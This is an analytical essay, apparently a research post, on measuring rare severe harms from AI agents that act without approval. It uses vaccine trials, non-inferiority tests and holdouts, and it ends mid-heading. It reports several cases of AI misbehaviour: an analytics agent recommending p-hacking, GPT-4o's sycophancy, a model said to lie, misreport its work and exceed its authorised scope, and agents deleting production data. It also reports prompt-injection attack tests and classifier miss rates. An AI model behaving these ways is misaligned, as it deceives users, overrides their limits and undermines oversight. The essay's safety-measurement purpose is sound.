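In August 1998, the United States licensed Wyeth's RotaShield, the first vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in young children. In the trials before licensing, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants and 1 of 4,633 controls had intussusception, a blockage that occurs when one part of the bowel folds into another. The difference was not significant, according to *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, a July 1999 report by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

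The rate was 2.3 times as high in the vaccinated group. But that group was more than twice as large, so even if the vaccine had no effect, at least five of the six cases would have occurred in that group about 39% of the time. An exact 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from about 0.26 to 109, so the trials could not rule out that the vaccine prevented about three quarters of cases or that it made them about a hundred times as common.

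In response to the five cases, the package insert listed intussusception as a possible adverse reaction, and the committee that advises CDC on vaccines recommended monitoring for it. By July 7, 1999, the national reporting system had received reports of 15 cases among vaccinated infants.

This evidence was still weak by the usual standard. Infants had received about 1.5 million doses by June, so 14 to 16 cases would have occurred within a week of a dose by chance. The system had received reports of only 11, though many cases probably went unreported. At one healthcare provider in California, the rate in the week after a dose was 5.7 times the rate among unvaccinated infants, but the confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 50.

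On July 16, CDC nevertheless recommended postponing vaccination, and Wyeth suspended distribution. CDC acknowledged that the data did not prove that the vaccine was responsible, but several sources suggested that it was. CDC also expected more data within months, and in most of the country the next rotavirus season was four to six months away. Postponing vaccination would therefore do little harm, so it was reasonable to act before the evidence was statistically significant.

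Wyeth withdrew all lots on October 15, 1999, according to the US drug regulator, the FDA (1999). A week later, the advisory committee withdrew its recommendation. Larger studies found that intussusception was 30 to 37 times as likely in infants three to seven days after their first dose as in unvaccinated infants. CDC's *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception* estimates one extra case per 5,000 to 11,000 vaccinated infants. At that rate, the original trials would have had only one or two extra cases on average, too few to distinguish from chance.

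Even after the withdrawal, CDC's *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation* said that those trials had shown the vaccine to be "safe and effective". The trials had shown that it was effective, but they provided very little evidence on whether it caused intussusception.

### The trial of the next vaccine

Merck was already developing another rotavirus vaccine, RotaTeq, and had to show that it did not carry a similar risk. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008) describes a trial in which Merck randomly assigned about 70,000 infants to receive RotaTeq or a placebo. It had two safety conditions. An independent board would consider stopping the trial if the vaccinated group ever had significantly more cases. At the end, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the relative risk (the vaccinated group's rate divided by the placebo group's)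 had to be no higher than 10.

In simulations of the design, a vaccine with no added risk met both conditions 94% of the time, while one with RotaShield's pattern of risk would have crossed a stopping boundary 85% to 91% of the time. Merck planned to enrol 60,000 infants first, and added 10,000 more when the results did not meet the second condition. Staff contacted families 7, 14 and 42 days after each dose and lost track of fewer than 0.1% of the infants, which is closer follow-up than most A/B tests give their users.

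*Safety and efficacy of a pentavalent human-bovine (WC3) reassortant rotavirus vaccine* (2006) reports intussusception within 42 days of a dose in six of 34,035 vaccinated infants and five of 34,003 in the placebo group. The estimated relative risk was 1.6, with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 6.4. This estimate differs from the simple ratio of 1.2 because it allows for the trial's staged design.

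The result made a risk as large as RotaShield's unlikely but did not rule out a smaller one. *Removing the Age Restrictions for Rotavirus Vaccination* cites four later studies of RotaTeq and a rival vaccine, Rotarix, which found that the risk rose four- to sixfold in the week after the first dose. The trials would not have detected an increase of that size. In absolute terms, the excess was about 1 to 6 cases per 100,000 vaccinated infants in five countries, according to *Assessment of risk of intussusception after pilot rollout of rotavirus vaccine*, while studies in some African countries found no increase.

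Licensing RotaTeq was still a good decision. The United States has about four million births a year, so an excess of that size would mean 40 to 240 extra cases annually. Before the vaccine, rotavirus caused about 50,000 hospital stays a year there, and in the trial the vaccine reduced hospital admissions and emergency visits for the main rotavirus types by 94.5%. A product can be worth having even if it causes harm that its trial missed, so the acceptable amount of harm should depend on the benefit.

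### Testing against a margin

Merck's second condition is a non-inferiority test, which starts from the assumption that the new version's harm is at least as large as a margin fixed in advance. The new version passes only if the data contradict that assumption, so it fails if there is too little data. An ordinary test starts from the assumption that the new version does no harm, so too little data can lead to a launch.

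In the confirmation example, a natural margin is the $1 gain divided by the $200,000 cost of a failure, or 0.5 additional severe failures per 100,000 users. The table shows how two rules would treat four possible results, assuming the gain is significant. Each range contains the increases that one-sided tests at the 5% level would not reject.

| Plausible increase per 100,000 users | Launch if harm is not significant | Launch if harm is below the margin |
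|---|---|---|
| −0.3 to +0.3 | Yes | Yes |
| −3 to +5 | Yes | No |
| +0.1 to +0.4 | No | Yes |
| +0.6 to +1.4 | No | No |

The rules lead to different decisions in the second and third rows. In the second, the usual rule allows the launch even though the company knows almost nothing about the harm. In the third, it would block a worthwhile change because the test was large enough to provide good evidence of extra failures, although these would cost 20 to 80 cents per user, less than the gain.

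A margin based on what is convenient to test can be far too wide. Heyse and colleagues write that Merck set its limit on relative risk at 10 because it expected only about eight cases among the first 60,000 infants. They also argue that only a small observed relative risk could have met this limit. But a limit of 10 still allows a large increase. In the confirmation example, a tenfold failure rate would mean 9 additional failures per 100,000 users and a loss of $18 per user.

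### Power when every guardrail must pass

Analysts usually size a non-inferiority test so that a version with no added harm passes 80% of the time. With the margin of 0.5 per 100,000 and a one-sided test at the 5% level, this requires 4.9 million users per arm.

That figure applies only if the act version is as safe as the ask version. If the act version caused 0.25 additional failures per 100,000, it would still be worth 50 cents per user, but the company would need about 22 million users per arm for the same power because the true harm would be closer to the margin.

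Most companies have several guardrails, and Spotify requires a version to pass all of them. A version that is too harmful on one guardrail has at most a 5% chance of passing that test, and requiring it to pass the others too can only lower its chance of passing overall. Spotify therefore doesn't need a stricter significance level for each guardrail.

Each added guardrail gives a harmless version another chance to fail, so each test needs more power. If ten independent guardrails each have 80% power, a harmless version passes all of them only 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, of the time. Spotify therefore divides the acceptable chance of rejecting a good change by the total number of tests, which is one for each guardrail plus one for success. With ten guardrails, a 20% chance overall becomes 1.8% for each test, so each needs 98.2% power.

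For severe failures, this correction raises the required sample from 4.9 million to about 11 million users per arm. A company could avoid much of the increase by reserving nearly the whole 20% for severe failures, because in a test with millions of users, a harmless version would almost never by chance fail guardrails such as page load time.

Spotify also runs the ordinary test for significant harm, which it calls "deterioration", on all success and guardrail metrics, as well as on metrics that have no margin. In its example of a typical experiment, podcast listening has to pass a non-inferiority test, but the share of users who experience a crash only has to show no significant increase. That is probably fine for crashes, which are common enough to detect. If an AI company tested rare, severe failures the same way, nearly every test would pass.

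### Margins for catastrophes

The required sample becomes impossibly large as failures get rarer and costlier. In each row of this table, severe failures cost users of the ask version an average of $2, and the margin is the increase that would cancel a $1 gain.

| Cost of one failure | Rate in the ask arm | Margin | Users needed per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 4.9 million |
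| $20 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 20 million | 495 million |
| $2 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 2 billion | 49 billion |

Almost no company could run the experiment in the second row, and the one in the third would need about six times the world's population in each arm.

A company could make the test feasible by widening the margin, but passing it would then be little help in deciding whether to launch. In the second row, a test with 5 million users per arm would need a margin of roughly 1 in 2 million, which would allow an extra loss of $10 per user in exchange for a gain of $1. It would be more honest to report that the test can't answer the question and look for other evidence.

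### When demanding proof does more harm

A company that refused to launch anything without such proof would also reject safer products. Suppose a new version halves severe failures from 1 to 0.5 per 100,000 users. It could not pass a test with 50,000 users per arm, because even if no failures occurred, a rate as high as 6 per 100,000 would still be plausible by the rule of three. The test would need about 930,000 users per arm to give the new version an 80% chance of passing. The company would keep the more dangerous version, which may never have passed such a test.

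The same demand would apply to every harm anyone could think of, including leaks, deletions, fraud and damage to third parties. Most launches would fail at least one of these tests for lack of data. Companies would then stop fixing things, or quietly stop listing harms.

Waiting for significance can also delay a benefit. Altman and Bland describe 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs, mostly streptokinase, after heart attacks. Only five were significant on their own, but together they showed a 22% reduction in deaths. Doctors were slow to recognize the benefit because they had taken the non-significant trials as evidence that the drugs didn't work.

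Even the withdrawal of RotaShield is debatable outside the United States. Rotavirus killed 20 to 40 American children a year but an estimated 600,000 children worldwide. When the advisory committee withdrew its recommendation, CDC noted that the decision might not apply where the disease burden was much greater. A risk of about one bowel obstruction per 10,000 infants could be worth taking in a country where many children die of diarrhoea.

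The rule of three ignores everything known before the test. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, consider a new contrast agent for medical scans. The old agent caused serious reactions in 0.15% of patients, and none of the first 167 patients given the new one had a reaction. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%, or 12 times the old agent's rate, which is implausibly high if the two agents are similar.

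Winkler and colleagues start with a prior, a probability distribution for the risk before the new data arrive. Their prior has an average of 0.15% and a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, the average falls to 0.022% and the 95% limit to 0.11%. The result depends heavily on the choice of prior, even among priors that supposedly contain no information. They conclude that analysts should state what they know and use all of it, instead of choosing a deliberately pessimistic number.

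Comparing cautious upper limits for two failure rates can hide a difference between them. If neither arm of an A/B test has a failure among its 50,000 users, the rule of three gives both an upper limit of 6 per 100,000. Subtracting one limit from the other gives an increase of zero, which would make the act version look perfectly safe. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that using the rule to compare options can produce incoherent assessments.

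### A Bayesian calculation

A company can use prior knowledge in the confirmation example too. Suppose that before the test, its experts think there is a 50% chance that the act version is as safe as the ask version, with 1 failure per 100,000 users, and a 50% chance that it is twice as dangerous. The act arm then has no failures among 50,000 users. The chance of this is 61% if the act version is as safe and 37% if it is twice as dangerous. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is twice as dangerous is now

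(0.5 × 0.37) / (0.5 × 0.37 + 0.5 × 0.61) ≈ 0.38

Doubling the risk would cost $2 per user, so the expected extra loss is about 76 cents. This is less than the $1 gain, so launching is a reasonable bet even though nobody has shown that the act version is safe. In the confirmation example, the company would lose the bet because the risk does double.

If the experts had started with a 70% probability of doubled risk, the uneventful test would have lowered it only to 59%. The expected loss would be $1.17, and the company should keep asking for approval. The test raises the highest prior probability at which launching makes sense from 50% to 62%, so the decision depends a little on the test but mostly on the experts' initial estimate.

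The test is much more informative about large increases. If the experts also feared that the act version might cause 20 failures per 100,000 users, seeing no failures among 50,000 users would nearly rule that out, because at that rate the chance of seeing none would be about 1 in 22,000. But for the $20 million failures that happen to 1 or 2 users in 10 million, the same test would lower a 50% probability only to 49.9%.

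A good prior can be hard to get. Kohavi and colleagues point out that companies running many experiments can estimate good priors from past results. That works well for the question they address, how often a new feature improves a product. It works badly for an agent that acts without approval if all the company's earlier agents asked for it. The experts would have to rely on other evidence, such as red-team attacks on the agent, and a company eager to launch could easily choose experts who aren't worried.

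### AI assistants that search for significance

People can also bias a test after it ends by trying different analyses until one gives the result they want, which is called p-hacking. AI assistants have made this much quicker. Meta built an agent that helps employees retrieve and diagnose the results of A/B tests. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) reported that some employees had asked the agent to find significant results. One asked, "Is there any 7-day period where [treatment group] is stat-sig?" Another had noticed that the result would be significant without a certain date, and asked for valid reasons to exclude that date.

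In several sessions, the agent recommended p-hacking, such as dropping days with unfavourable readings. Meta had designed the agent so that the language model chose which analyses to run and ordinary code calculated every number. That prevents invented figures, but a correctly calculated result can still mislead if someone picked it from many others. With 20 independent comparisons and no true effect, the chance of at least one significant improvement is about 40%. That many comparisons once took an analyst hours, but the agent can return each one in seconds.

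Daley and colleagues describe cases in which people were searching for benefits, but the same method can hide harm. Six severe failures in the act arm and none in the ask arm would be a significant difference. If someone found a reason to exclude a day with one of those failures, the difference would no longer be significant, and the usual rule would allow the launch. Discarding data at random makes a non-inferiority test harder to pass, but the test does not protect against someone discarding the failures.

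Meta now audits completed sessions for searches across metrics or time windows, exclusions added afterwards, and tests extended after someone has seen the results. Daley and colleagues accept that engineers may look anywhere when hunting for a bug, but they want teams to base launch decisions on the metrics, success criteria and duration they fixed before the experiment. A company testing for severe failures should also fix its margin and prior before the experiment, since anyone who has seen the results can choose values that permit the launch.

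## How small undetected harms add up over many launches

A company can set its margin and analysis before every experiment and still let severe failures become more common. Each launch may raise the failure rate by too little for its test to detect, and the next test then compares a new version with one that already includes that increase. After enough launches, the total increase can be very large, even though no single test showed significant harm.

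### Fifty increases of 5%

Suppose the assistant in the confirmation example starts with 1 severe failure per 100,000 users per fortnight, and each launch raises the current rate by 5%. After fifty launches the rate is 1.05⁵⁰, or about 11.5 times as high. With the earlier sample-size formula, the number of users needed per arm is:

One launch: n = 7.85 × (1 + 1.05)/100,000 ÷ (0.05/100,000)² ≈ 640 million

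All fifty: n = 7.85 × (1 + 11.5)/100,000 ÷ (10.5/100,000)² ≈ 90,000

The total rise is about 210 times as large as the first step, and the required sample shrinks with the square of the difference to be detected. A test with 90,000 users per arm should produce only about 11 failures in total. That is few for a formula that assumes a normal distribution, but an exact test of the same size also has about 79% power.

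The next table adds an everyday gain of 30 cents per user from each launch. Each severe failure still costs $200,000.

| Launches | Failures per 100,000 users | Users per arm to detect the total rise | Total gain per user | Total extra loss per user | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 640 million | $0.30 | $0.10 | +$0.20 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 5.2 million | $3.00 | $1.26 | +$1.74 |
| 25 | 3.4 | 600,000 | $7.50 | $4.77 | +$2.73 |
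| 50 | 11.5 | 90,000 | $15.00 | $20.93 | −$5.93 |

The first 23 launches are each worth making. The first costs users 10 cents in extra failures, but the same 5% increase costs more as the failure rate climbs, and the fiftieth launch costs them $1.09. A test of ordinary value would show the same 30-cent gain every time, so the company would have no sign that it should have stopped after the 23rd. Detecting the increase in failures from even the fiftieth launch alone would take about 59 million users per arm.

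The calculation assumes that every launch raises the rate, that the increases multiply, that people use the assistant equally often throughout, and that the company counts every failure. Multiplying makes sense if each launch lets the agent take 5% more steps without being asked, or leads people to check 5% fewer of them. If each launch adds a separate danger, such as access to one more application, the increases add rather than multiply. Fifty additions of 0.05 per 100,000 bring the rate to only 3.5 per 100,000, and detecting that rise takes about 565,000 users per arm.

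### Why selection pushes the rate upwards

Companies keep the changes with the best measured gains, so the effects of their launches on the failure rate can't be assumed to mostly cancel, as random changes would. If each launch were equally likely to raise or lower the rate by about 5%, fifty launches would leave it between 0.7 and 1.4 times its starting level about two thirds of the time.

Suppose half of all proposed changes make the assistant ask less often, adding 30 cents of everyday value and causing 5% more severe failures, and the other half do the reverse. With 10,000 users per arm, the standard error is about 28 cents, so a measured gain must be at least 55 cents to be significant. The first kind of change passes 18% of the time and the second about 0.1%. More than 99% of launches therefore raise the failure rate, although the company never chose to raise it.

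The same filter exaggerates the gains. A change worth 30 cents passes only if luck adds at least another 25. This is the winner's curse: estimates for the changes that win are too high on average, because luck helped them win. Kessler, in *Overcoming the Winner’s Curse*, gives the average overstatement for a change with a known true gain as

s × φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z)), where z = (launch threshold − true gain) / s

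Here s is the standard error, φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and 1 − Φ(z) is the area under the curve beyond z. For the 30-cent change, the overstatement is 41 cents, so the average winner appears to be worth 71 cents. For the $1 gain in the original example, which the test nearly always detects, the overstatement is less than 4 cents.

If the company added up its fifty winning tests, it would report a gain of about $35 per user. The true gain would be $15, and the severe failures would cost $21. Some real launches bring no gain, so users get only the extra failures. Kohavi and colleagues calculate that at companies where only about one idea in ten works, more than half of the significant results from tests with 20% power would be false positives.

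Kessler applied a correction to the measured gains from features that Amazon tested in 2023, assuming for simplicity that they all followed the same launch rule. The corrected total was nearly 60% smaller than the sum of the measured gains, and about 80% smaller for one product group. The bias persists however many experiments a company adds up, according to *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*.

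The correction pulls each estimate towards the average of past results, and pulls noisy estimates hardest. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues tested a version of it on 167 experiments that Meta had repeated on new samples (*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, 2026). The corrected estimates missed the repeat results by 21% less than the raw ones did.

This corrects exaggerated gains well, but it can't recover harm that the experiments missed. The method from Mudd and colleagues usually pulls estimates towards zero, which is reasonable for ordinary metrics. But with 10,000 users per arm, the estimated extra loss from severe failures has a standard error of about $9. If true losses typically differ from zero by 10 cents, the correction would keep about one ten-thousandth of each measured loss. The company would conclude that the fifty launches did almost no harm, individually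 or together.

### Biocreep in medicine

Medical researchers call a similar problem biocreep. A new treatment can pass a non-inferiority trial even if it is slightly worse than the standard one. It can then become the standard for the next trial, which may accept something slightly worse again. Beryl and Vach (2011) describe this cycle in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?* and set out to look for it in every non-inferiority trial of efficacy registered over seven years.

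The margins can be wide. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, a study of registered and published trials, reports that regulators typically want a new drug to preserve at least half of the older drug's effect. If three successive drugs each preserved exactly half of their predecessor's effect, the third would keep an eighth of the original effect.

Patients who don't follow their assigned treatment make this more likely. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* describes four successive treatments that are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% less effective than the original standard. If 10% of a trial's patients cross over to the other treatment, the two groups look more alike, and the chance of wrongly accepting an inferior treatment can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. The same would happen in an A/B test if people in the act arm turned the approval prompts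 back on.

*A victim of its own progress*, an article on drugs that prevent migraine, recommends tying each margin at least partly to the original trials against placebo. The baseline also matters in the confirmation example, where a margin of 0.5 additional failures per 100,000 over the previous version would permit each of the first 48 launches, but the same margin over the original version would permit only eight.

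### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An OpenAI update to GPT-4o is the best-documented case of AI changes that seemed harmless individually. The company often tests many small adjustments to a model's training separately, then combines them into one release candidate. This update combined changes to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI later wrote that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and validated their doubts, anger and impulses.

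One change added a training reward for answers that users were likely to give a thumbs up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, that OpenAI ran A/B tests on several candidates, including one that staff called HH. Users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off because it was too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user. Three employees said the team had opened a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. By OpenAI's own, milder account, some testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. OpenAI had no pre-launch evaluation for sycophancy.

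OpenAI decided to launch based on the user data, starting on April 24 and finishing the next day. Complaints came quickly. By April 27, OpenAI had decided that the launch was a mistake, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On April 28 it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI first blamed the model's flattery on too much attention to short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. In a longer explanation, the company also concluded that no launch is really "small". Lambert's explanation, in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025), is that researchers naturally trust what they can measure over a gut feeling, especially when perhaps hundreds of measurements look good. That seems more plausible than the theory that OpenAI made the model flattering on purpose, which Lambert also rejects.

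OpenAI rolled back to a version from late March, called GG, to keep that version's gains in maths, science and coding. But GG was sycophantic too. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that "the last couple of" updates had the problem. A test of HH against GG could therefore have measured only the flattery that HH added to GG's.

The fault was flattery, not an autonomous action, and it was common enough for users to notice within days, whereas a 5% rise in severe failures would produce no outcry. Two lessons still apply to autonomous actions. Separate checks can miss the combined effect of several changes, and the previous version may be a poor standard of safety. OpenAI did test the combined model on users, but its metrics did not measure sycophancy well. A longer comparison with an older version would also have missed the problem if it had measured only ratings and daily visits.

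### Holdouts

A holdout is a group of users whom a company keeps on an old version while everyone else receives its launches. After some months, the company compares the two groups to measure the launches' combined effect. The company has to choose the holdout at random before the launches begin, as the monitoring company Datadog points out, so holdouts usually can't measure past launches.

In *Holdouts*, an article for the testing company Eppo, Martini (2023) writes that a holdout usually shows a smaller gain than the sum of the separate tests, and sometimes a much smaller one. Martini would celebrate a holdout that confirmed 80% of the sum, but would suspect faulty testing if it confirmed 20%. Spotify's *What is a Holdout Group?* reports that the company's holdouts have shown some experiments to have a negative effect together even though each was positive individually.

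A small holdout can be enough to detect a large increase in severe failures. Suppose the company in the confirmation example has ten million users and keeps 1% of them on the old version. After the fifty launches, the other 9.9 million would have more than 1,100 failures in two weeks, enough to estimate the new rate well. The 100,000 people in the holdout would have about one failure, compared with about 11 at the new rate. The company would detect the difference more than 99% of the time. Detecting a doubling of the failure rate would take a holdout of about 1.3 million people for two weeks, or the original 100,000 for six months.

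The comparison depends on keeping the groups separate. People who clear their cookies or switch devices can end up in the other group, and changes to shared systems reach everyone. If such contamination exposed the holdout to 30% of the added risk, its failure rate would rise to about 4 per 100,000. The launches would then appear to have multiplied the failure rate by less than three instead of by 11.5.

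Holdouts also cost money, because engineers have to keep old code working and support staff have to know both versions. GrowthBook's *holdouts deep dive* adds that ordinary tests lose power because they can't use the people held back. A company also gives up revenue from improvements those people would have paid for. Statsig's *Don’t be a Holdout holdout* describes one of Facebook's most expensive holdouts, a long-running group that sees no advertisements.

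Keeping people on an old version raises an ethical problem if the new one is better. Spotify's *cumulative holdback evaluation* says most teams therefore keep the group small, limit how long it lasts and periodically replace its members. These practices are fair to users, but replacing members can let small harms go undetected again. Facebook replaces its holdouts every six months, according to Eppo. If the fifty launches took five years, each six-month holdout would cover five of them. The rise over those five would be only 28%, which would take about 23 million users per arm to detect. A company could avoid this by moving the replacement members onto the original version instead of the current one.

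The holdout should still receive urgent safety fixes, since nobody should lose a database for the sake of an experiment. The comparison then measures only the remaining launches, so the company has to estimate the benefit of the fixes separately. In the confirmation example, the people in the holdout are better off after fifty launches, and the ethical concern shifts to the 9.9 million users who received those launches.

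### When the model keeps changing

Unlike an old button, an old model can get worse as the world around it changes. In Martini's example, a company freezes the holdout's recommendation model while retraining everyone else's on recent data. The new version then looks better than it is, because the old one relies on stale data. A frozen agent would likewise meet redesigned websites, changed tools and new kinds of attack, so it might fail more often than it did at first. That would hide some of the harm that the launches had added.

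Cursor ships new versions of its Composer model as often as every five hours, so a six-month holdout could span more than 800 of them. Retraining the old design on current data would make the comparison fairer, but the company would have to develop two models at once.

A cheaper design gives everyone the current model and keeps the old approval rules for the holdout. This measures the harm from loosening the rules, which is probably what a company most needs to know about added autonomy. It would not detect a change in the model itself, such as a growing tendency to act without permission, because both groups would use the same model.

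### Launches that reduce harm

Launches also include fixes, so harm need not grow. Four fixes that each halved the rate of severe failures would more than cancel fifty increases of 5%. Such fixes are realistic. Railway, for example, made a whole class of disasters reversible when it began keeping deleted data for 48 hours.

Companies also turn down risky versions. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers had expected a major improvement, especially in handling tasks without human help. The model was also less "lazy" than its predecessor. But *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope and accurately reported what it had done. *OpenAI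 Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, on the need to balance staying within scope against avoiding laziness.

This is strong evidence against the idea that companies launch every version that takes more actions without being asked. OpenAI found the problem by testing for it directly, without waiting for users to suffer severe failures. But it compared the model only with its predecessor, which can still let through a series of regressions that are each too small to notice.

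Fixes also tend to come after somebody notices a failure, and they can look bad in the usual metrics. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as its default model with GPT-5, which was less validating and which outside experts judged safer. Some users found it cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. This shows how a product team can come to treat a safety improvement as a problem to solve, though it doesn't mean OpenAI undid the fix.

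Whether launches add or remove harm overall is therefore a question for each company's own records. For every launch, including fixes, a useful record would contain:

1. what the agent could newly do without approval, or could no longer do;
2. the measured gain, corrected for the winner's curse;
3. an estimate, made before the launch, of how much it would change the rate of severe failures, with a plausible range;
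4. the number of severe failures in each arm of the test, even if it was zero;
5. the results of the same safety evaluations on the new version, the previous one and a fixed original.

The company could multiply the estimated changes to gauge their combined effect on the failure rate, and check the result against a holdout. It could also pool the failure counts from all its tests. In the fifty-launch example, that would reveal the upward trend with about 3 million users per arm in each test, far fewer than the 640 million needed to detect the first step alone. A smaller company could at least review the first column. If forty launches removed a chance for someone to stop the agent and only two added one, the company should have a good reason before concluding that severe failures weren't rising.

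## Measuring rare harm deliberately instead of waiting for it

A company that waits for severe failures learns about them slowly, even if it keeps a good record of every launch, and in the confirmation example each failure costs somebody $200,000. It can learn much faster by staging dangerous situations where nothing real can break and counting how many end in failure. Car makers do the same when they crash cars into walls. To convert the result into a failure rate for ordinary use, the company also needs to know how often such situations arise.

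### Multiplying two rates

Let d be the share of users for whom the agent attempts a catastrophic action during a fortnight, and let m be the share of those attempts that nobody and nothing stops. Then

severe failures per user = d × m

The confirmation example would fit an agent that attempts such an action for 2 users in 100,000. The act arm has no check, so m is 100% and the failure rate is 2 per 100,000. If people in the ask arm refuse half the attempts, m is 50% and the rate is 1 per 100,000.

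The company can measure m without waiting for a real attempt. For example, it could show each of 100 testers one dangerous request for approval, on a computer where approving it does nothing. If 50 refuse, the 95% confidence interval for m runs from about 40% to 60%. An A/B test needed 2.4 million users per arm to detect the same protection.

If d is the same in both arms, it cancels out of the ratio between their failure rates, so the company can tell which arm is safer without knowing d. But it needs d to decide whether the extra safety is worth giving up the $1 gain. Removing approval costs d × 50% × $200,000 per user, which equals $1 when d is 1 in 100,000. If engineers could only say that d was between 0.5 and 8 per 100,000, the cost would be between 50 cents and $8 per user. Recruiting more testers would not narrow that range much.

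### One dangerous command for each of 1,053 people

Anthropic ran a large study of this kind before making auto mode the default in Claude Code in August 2026. In auto mode, a classifier (a second AI model) replaces most approval prompts and tries to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer approach or asks the user. Auto mode therefore falls between the two arms of the confirmation example.

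A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with the classifier's on the same commands.

| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
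|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers let through 86.4% of the dangerous commands, about 7.8 times as many as the classifier, which let through 11.0%. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

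Suppose these rates applied to the confirmation example, with d still at 2 per 100,000. Asking for approval would lead to 1.73 severe failures per 100,000 users and auto mode to 0.22. Auto mode would then save about $3 per user in severe losses, on top of the $1 gain in convenience. Agents in auto mode work for longer without interruption, so they may attempt more dangerous actions. But they would have to attempt about 7.8 times as many per user before auto mode led to as many severe failures as asking.

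The study's main weakness is that the testers weren't working on their own projects. People would probably read a prompt more carefully if their own database were at stake. But the testers may also have been more careful than usual because they knew someone was evaluating them. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas a real mistake can look routine. And if many testers saw the same command, the classifier's 937 blocks are weaker evidence than blocks of 937 different commands would be.

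The study also compares the classifier with typical reviewers, but someone who refuses more than 89% of dangerous commands would be safer with the prompts than with the classifier. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* described auto mode as "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action. The company still recommends personally reviewing high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

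### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review. A model graded the severity of any harm out of 10 and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, the agent did serious harm (7 or higher, such as deleting production data) that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

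These figures are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose the pipeline flagged 1 in 1,000 manual sessions and 1 in 200 auto mode sessions. The rates of serious harm would then be 6.3 per 100,000 manual sessions and 12 per 100,000 auto mode sessions, which reverses the comparison. Auto mode would have the higher rate whenever the pipeline flagged its sessions more than 2.6 times as often as manual sessions.

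That could happen if a blocked command is enough to get a session flagged. Many flagged auto mode sessions would then contain only attempts that the classifier stopped, which would lower the percentage with serious harm. People also chose their own mode at the time, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The figures are mildly reassuring, but the study with testers is much better evidence.

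### Zero successes in 720 attempts

Agents also face prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file to turn the agent against its user. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 such attacks ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models tested in auto mode.

If all 720 attempts were independent, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.4% on the success rate. But ten runs of the same attack are likely to end the same way. If they always did, the test would amount to 72 independent attempts and the limit would be about 4%. The right figure is somewhere in between. For example, if the correlation between runs of the same attack were 0.5, the 720 attempts would be equivalent to about 131 independent ones, and the limit would be 2.3%.

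The test provides little evidence about the classifier. When the Claude models ran with permission checks bypassed, the attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average. That is about two successes in 2,160 attempts across three models, and a fall from two to zero could easily be luck. The attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, even with its own automatic reviewer on, so they weren't feeble. The Claude models seem to have resisted nearly all of them without help.

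An upper limit also covers only attacks like those in the sample. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* (Crosley, 2026) reports that a security researcher later published an attack that worked in three of five runs on one of the same models. Because attackers search for a system's weak points, a low average failure rate over a fixed set of attacks is less reassuring than a low average failure rate for accidents.

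Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The 7% figure includes attacks Anthropic had seen, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a miss rate for real use. On a separate set of attacks Anthropic hadn't seen, the stronger classifier caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

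### Miss rates from 6% to 81%

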